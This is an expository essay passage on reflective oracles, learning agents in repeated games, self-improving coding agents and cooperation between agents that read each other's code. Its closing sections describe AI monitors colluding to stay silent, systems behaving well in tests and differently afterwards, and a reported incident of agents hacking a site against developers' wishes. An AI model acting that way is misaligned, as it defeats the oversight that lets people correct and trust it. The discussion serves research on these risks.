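Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the rules for a reflective oracle do not determine which one the agents play. Suppose two drivers each keep left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. There are three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play, as a shared convention does among people.

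Agents with different oracles may therefore fail to coordinate. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will keep left and the other's predicts that both will keep right, they collide. Each oracle gives correct answers about agents that use it, but each driver is facing an agent that uses a different oracle.

An agent's oracle also affects what it can believe. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that every strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable. An agent's hypotheses might therefore leave out a rival that uses a different oracle. The researchers describe a shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

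### A set that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a large set of hypotheses with a grain of truth. They list every program that can toss coins and consult a particular oracle. Some of these programs sometimes run forever without producing an output, and no program can identify all of those that do. The oracle divides the probability of running forever among the possible outputs, so every program on the list describes a complete environment.

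A Bayesian agent predicts using a weighted mixture of all the environments on the list. A program with access to the oracle can compute this mixture, so the mixture is on the list too. The agent then finds the best action given this prediction by using the oracle to compare the values of its actions, as in matching pennies. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may choose between them at random without making the agent worse off.

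The complete agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle, and the list includes an environment that contains it. Agents of this kind can include one another among their hypotheses. The list also covers every computable strategy, so these agents can learn about simpler opponents.

### How far from computable?

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could compute the oracle's answer to a question about what the second program will do, and then do the opposite. The second program would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

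The 2015 proof gave no method for constructing an oracle for all questions. Leike and colleagues found a method that works in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm assigns each of the first k questions a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their behaviour contradicts the assigned values. If it finds no contradiction, it moves on to stage k + 1, where it adds a question and refines the earlier values slightly. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries other values.

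Each stage has only finitely many options, and because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of choices never fails. The algorithm therefore revises each stage only finitely many times, and its values converge to a reflective oracle. But no general test shows when the revisions have ended, so Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities computable only in the limit applies here too.

### What learning agents converge to

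A grain of truth does not always lead agents to an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on what they know and how they explore.

| Agents | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents | The game and one another's strategies | A Nash equilibrium from the first round |
| Bayesian agents | The repeated game, but not the strategies | Play eventually comes close to an equilibrium |
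| Bayesian agents | Neither | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Thompson samplers | Neither | Each agent's strategy becomes very likely to be close to a best reply |

Leike and colleagues illustrate the third case with repeated matching pennies. Player 1 repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by learning and exploiting the other's pattern. But each begins almost certain that departing from its routine will bring a payoff of 0 forever. Winning even a third of the time seems better than taking that risk, so neither tries anything else or discovers that its belief is wrong.

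Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true before drawing again. It eventually tries actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. For any margin above zero, the probability that each agent's strategy is within that margin of a best reply tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents do not initially know that other agents exist. Their strategies may still be poor for situations that never arise, since they have no chance to learn about them.

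Exploration of this kind can be harmful, particularly where a single mistake does permanent damage. The Alignment Forum post *attacking the grain of truth problem* accepts that the 2016 result shows the problem is solvable, but objects that Thompson samplers must give up long stretches of play to exploration before they converge. It suggests that milder exploration might work under some extra assumptions.

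MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that the result resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later concluded that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, the second case in the table. Their 2025 paper supplies the proof. Each player starts with a belief that gives some weight to every strategy computable with the shared oracle, then plays a best reply to that belief. The players do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

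Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their result avoids two earlier impossibility theorems. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set, some deterministic strategy in the set always takes actions that the randomising one might plausibly take. The new set violates this assumption because it contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program number t would do and then tends to do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list of programs, so in the round matching its number it takes an action that the randomising strategy never takes in that round.

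The other theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games with small random amounts added to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if two actions are exactly equally good, and the added amounts almost never leave an exact tie. Deterministic players in matching pennies then either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games do not allow payoffs with arbitrary real-valued noise. The oracle can also produce an exact tie by slightly changing the players' expectations through its treatment of programs that never stop.

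### Cooperation between similar agents

The 2025 convergence theorem allows agents either to cooperate or to defect. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection is an equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating until the other player defects is also an equilibrium if each player values the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy and predicts its future actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on this agent assumed that a set of strategies containing the agent itself exists, but did not construct one. Reflective oracles provide such a set. Using it makes the agent's beliefs about itself consistent, but does not show that two such agents would cooperate.

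In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use self-prediction to argue for cooperation. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. It follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action with the best expected outcome when the choice itself counts as evidence. Unlike FairBot, it does not need its opponent's source code.

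Suppose an agent in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma believes that its opponent will match its choice with probability m, whichever action it takes. With the payoffs used earlier, it expects 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − m) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if m is above 2/3. If m is 1, this is Rapoport's argument for cooperation between players who reason alike. Causal decision theorists reject it, because one player's choice does not cause the other to cooperate.

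Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, the strategy only has to be optimal given the agent's beliefs, including those about this similarity. They report a proof that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses have a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to construct hypotheses that do.

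That result does not guarantee cooperation even between exact copies. Suppose each agent wrongly believes that if it cooperated, its copy would still defect. Both then defect, and each correctly predicts the other's defection. Because neither ever cooperates, neither sees evidence against its mistaken belief. The agents can remain in a subjective embedded equilibrium of mutual defection, although each would cooperate if it knew how similar they were.

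The agents' initial beliefs might make this mistake less likely. Meulemans and colleagues have the agents start by giving higher probability to universes that shorter programs can describe. Two similar agents can share much of one description, so universes that contain similar agents get extra weight. Meulemans and colleagues report a proof that, under these beliefs, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its surroundings. But that information may be too little to make the agent cooperate. In the example above, an agent that puts m at 0.6 treats its own choice as evidence about its opponent and still defects.

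## What do these results say about AI systems that are actually being built?

The theorems about successors concern agents that act only on what they can prove, and current self-improving systems don't work that way. The theorems about cooperation concern programs that can read each other's code and prove facts about it, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. Some of the difficulties still appear in other forms.

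### Self-improvement by testing

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements. It keeps an archive of agents, repeatedly selects parents from it, and has each parent modify its own code to produce a new agent. Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself.

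Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system never has to infer from the existence of a proof that a change is good. Testing also makes self-rewriting programs practical. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no program that rewrites itself in this way could feasibly be implemented until capable language-model agents appeared.

However, a good score is evidence only about situations like those tested. Even after a thousand independent tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testing one version also doesn't show what changes that version will go on to make. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this by also considering an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. That gives some evidence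 about later changes, but only from descendants the system has already produced.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter the outer procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents. Hyperagents, a more recent system, can also edit its own method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how this can go wrong. Some of the benchmark tasks involved self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check of a server's identity. The part of the system that makes improvements responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

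### The limits of automatic approval

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any automatic gate can reliably decide which changes to accept. Their gate is a program that receives the current agent p and a candidate q, and always stops after approving or rejecting q. It is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. In their simplest example, a program's true score is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it does anything else or never stops.

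No gate is both sound and complete, even for this simple score. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that runs the gate on p and itself, then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if it rejects q. The gate is therefore either unsound, because it approves a q that is no improvement on p, or incomplete, because it rejects a q that is.

Requiring the search to find only one improvement, and only when the list contains one, does not help. The first program on the list can output 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, while every other entry is a copy of p. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate always stops and is right with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the more probable answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but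 it still exists.

Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean, so the practical question is how much those theorems imply. They acknowledge that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding nontrivial questions about what programs compute. A gate can remain sound by rejecting every candidate it cannot assess, including q, though it then misses an improvement that perhaps no designer would want.

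The same reservation applies to their result about gates that require a proof. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p scores 0. That may be true because p runs forever, and no sound system with mechanically checkable proofs can prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does. The result does not show what proportion of useful changes the gate would miss.

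The Löbian obstacle is different, because it does not depend on a contrived candidate and arises even for an exact copy of the agent.

Time limits restore both guarantees, but for a different score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate has a finite list of candidates. The gate can run each candidate for T steps and pick one that scores better than p. The earlier trick now fails because q runs the gate. If q finished in t steps, with t no greater than T, the gate would have to simulate all t of them, and q would then take more than t steps. This is a contradiction, so q cannot finish within T steps.

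A gate that is perfect by this measure can still approve a series of harmful changes. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the measured score counts only correct answers that arrive in time:

| Version | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
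| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version speeds up one task and gives up on another. The gate approves every step because the measured score rises, although the true score falls from 10 to 5. This result is more relevant to current systems than the impossibility theorems, because it needs neither self-reference nor an adversary. It shows only that this decline is possible, but Pu and colleagues cite a case in which acceptance scores rose while an external measure of correctness fell. Moser and colleagues suggest re-evaluating occasionally with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in the table. They do not say how quickly performance could decline if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

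### Does the Löbian obstacle matter in practice?

One argument that these results matter in practice is that an AI system might make a billion small changes to itself as it becomes far more capable. To keep the total risk of a disastrous change below 1 per cent, the average risk per change must be about one in 100 billion. Showing this through independent tests would take about 300 billion trials of each change without a failure.

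Defenders of MIRI's research doubted that careful informal reasoning could reach such confidence either. One defender imagined a researcher who runs as a computer emulation of his own brain and tries to make himself superintelligent without changing his values. The defender expected the researcher to end up with different values, stop functioning, or realise that he could not be confident enough to make most of the changes. Formal proof was the only method the defender knew that might be reliable enough. Since the first system cannot examine the design of its millionth successor, it needs a general argument that each generation will build only safe successors. A proof-based system needs the reflection principle to make that argument.

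A critic with experience in program verification replied that a system can restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move that might be possible between them. A machine can then check whether any sequence of listed moves leads to a harmful state. If none does, the real system cannot reach one either. Such techniques already work on fairly complex software. The critic also found it implausible that human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem, and asked for a concrete example of the obstacle in a realistic system.

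The defender answered that these techniques analyse the detailed behaviour of a particular program, whereas a distant successor might use principles its ancestors don't understand. The critic had also proposed accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety, but that design runs into the obstacle.

The calculation about a billion changes is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that one bad change is irreversible. If developers can detect most failures and restore an earlier version, they can tolerate far more risk per change. However, the certificate experiment shows that a harmful change can survive many revisions. Proof also removes only some of the risk. If the system's description of the world or its definition of safety is wrong, any proof that relies on it may be misleading.

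A fixed outer procedure, which critics of Demski's programme also favour, avoids the obstacle because the system never has to approve a new way of approving changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine has such a procedure. Its developers leave the task of making it modifiable to future work, and Hyperagents has already taken a step towards this. The obstacle would matter if such a system had to justify a new approval procedure by proof, but so far these systems rely on tests.

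### Language models that read strategies

A more immediate difficulty for proof-based cooperation is finding the proofs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. He points to a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models offer an alternative because they can read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without a proof.

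Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. But the opponent in this test was as simple as possible. Predicting a program that reads its opponent's code, as FairBot does, could be much harder.

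The researchers also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. Each agent could examine the other's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

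The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than them. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could form stable populations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

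These results are weak evidence for cooperation through code reading. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. The experiment therefore does not show that access to code would produce cooperation in a one-shot game.

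In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document written in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it, and the other has no move. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with this rule. Löb's theorem proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, but Mirror shared with itself only because the language model picked that option, and another model might not.

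Strategies that relied on general impressions of their opponents were easier to exploit. The runner-up, Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with opponents it considers too generous. It took everything from four strategies that shared with it, including one meant to share only with strategies that seem cooperative or kind. The strategy that always takes came last, because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. The game assumes that the documents are accurate, since the language model follows them when it decides, but a real agent could publish a cooperative policy and act on a different one.

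### Partial information about the opponent

Real agents often know something about one another without knowing each other's complete strategy or source code. They may have seen each other's past behaviour, or know that they run on the same model. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge with a library of eight programs. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight.

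The experiments vary two quantities, transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. At 0 the information reveals nothing about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Caution is the minimum probability that a program requires before it cooperates. For example, suppose DupocBot assigns probability 0.5 to facing a copy of itself, 0.25 to CooperateBot and 0.25 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which have a total probability of 0.75, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

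This version of DupocBot gets its information from a noisy signal based on how similar programs are, either in their behaviour or in their code. It is exploitable because it may cooperate with a DefectBot that it mistakes for another program. The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and repeated the population simulations they had run with full source code.

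With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more information:

| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

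The exact thresholds have little meaning outside this model. Sudden changes are unsurprising because there are only eight programs, and each switches from defection to cooperation at a fixed probability. The results also assume that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find them, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. Real AI systems do not come from a short list that everyone knows, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and language models.

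One of their theorems does not depend on the library. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Information about an opponent therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals how the opponent will act in the actual game. An AI system that can distinguish tests from real use can behave well in the tests and differently afterwards. This would also undermine a gate that approves successors by testing them.

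### Agreements and collusion

Transparency between agents could help the people they work for. Two companies might use AI agents to negotiate a contract that benefits both, if each agent can check that the other will keep its side. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that auditors could inspect strategies written as code more easily than the internal workings of a neural network. Levine describes a related proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer. Before a game starts, the people the agents represent could agree to change their agents' options and incentives so that none of those people ends up worse off, even if they cannot predict how the agents will play.

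The same transparency could let agents collude against those people. Suppose two AI systems check each other's work, and each earns a reward for reporting the other's faults. If both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, but each does better by reporting regardless of what the other does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where silence counts as cooperation. Two copies of DupocBot with large enough search limits would both stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this because some safety methods have AI systems debate or monitor one another. Levine warns that people might be unable to detect such collusion.

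Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed individually irrational. But according to Levine, the agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. The incident shows that AI agents can work together against their developers' wishes, but it doesn't show that these agents cooperated by predicting one another, as FairBots do.

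Whether transparency is desirable therefore depends on the task. Duclaux and colleagues propose that designers control what agents can learn about each other. Developers could give human auditors full access to a monitoring system while telling the system little about the agents it monitors. Limiting what the system knows may be hard when it and the agents are copies of the same model, since each could learn a good deal about the others by examining its own behaviour.
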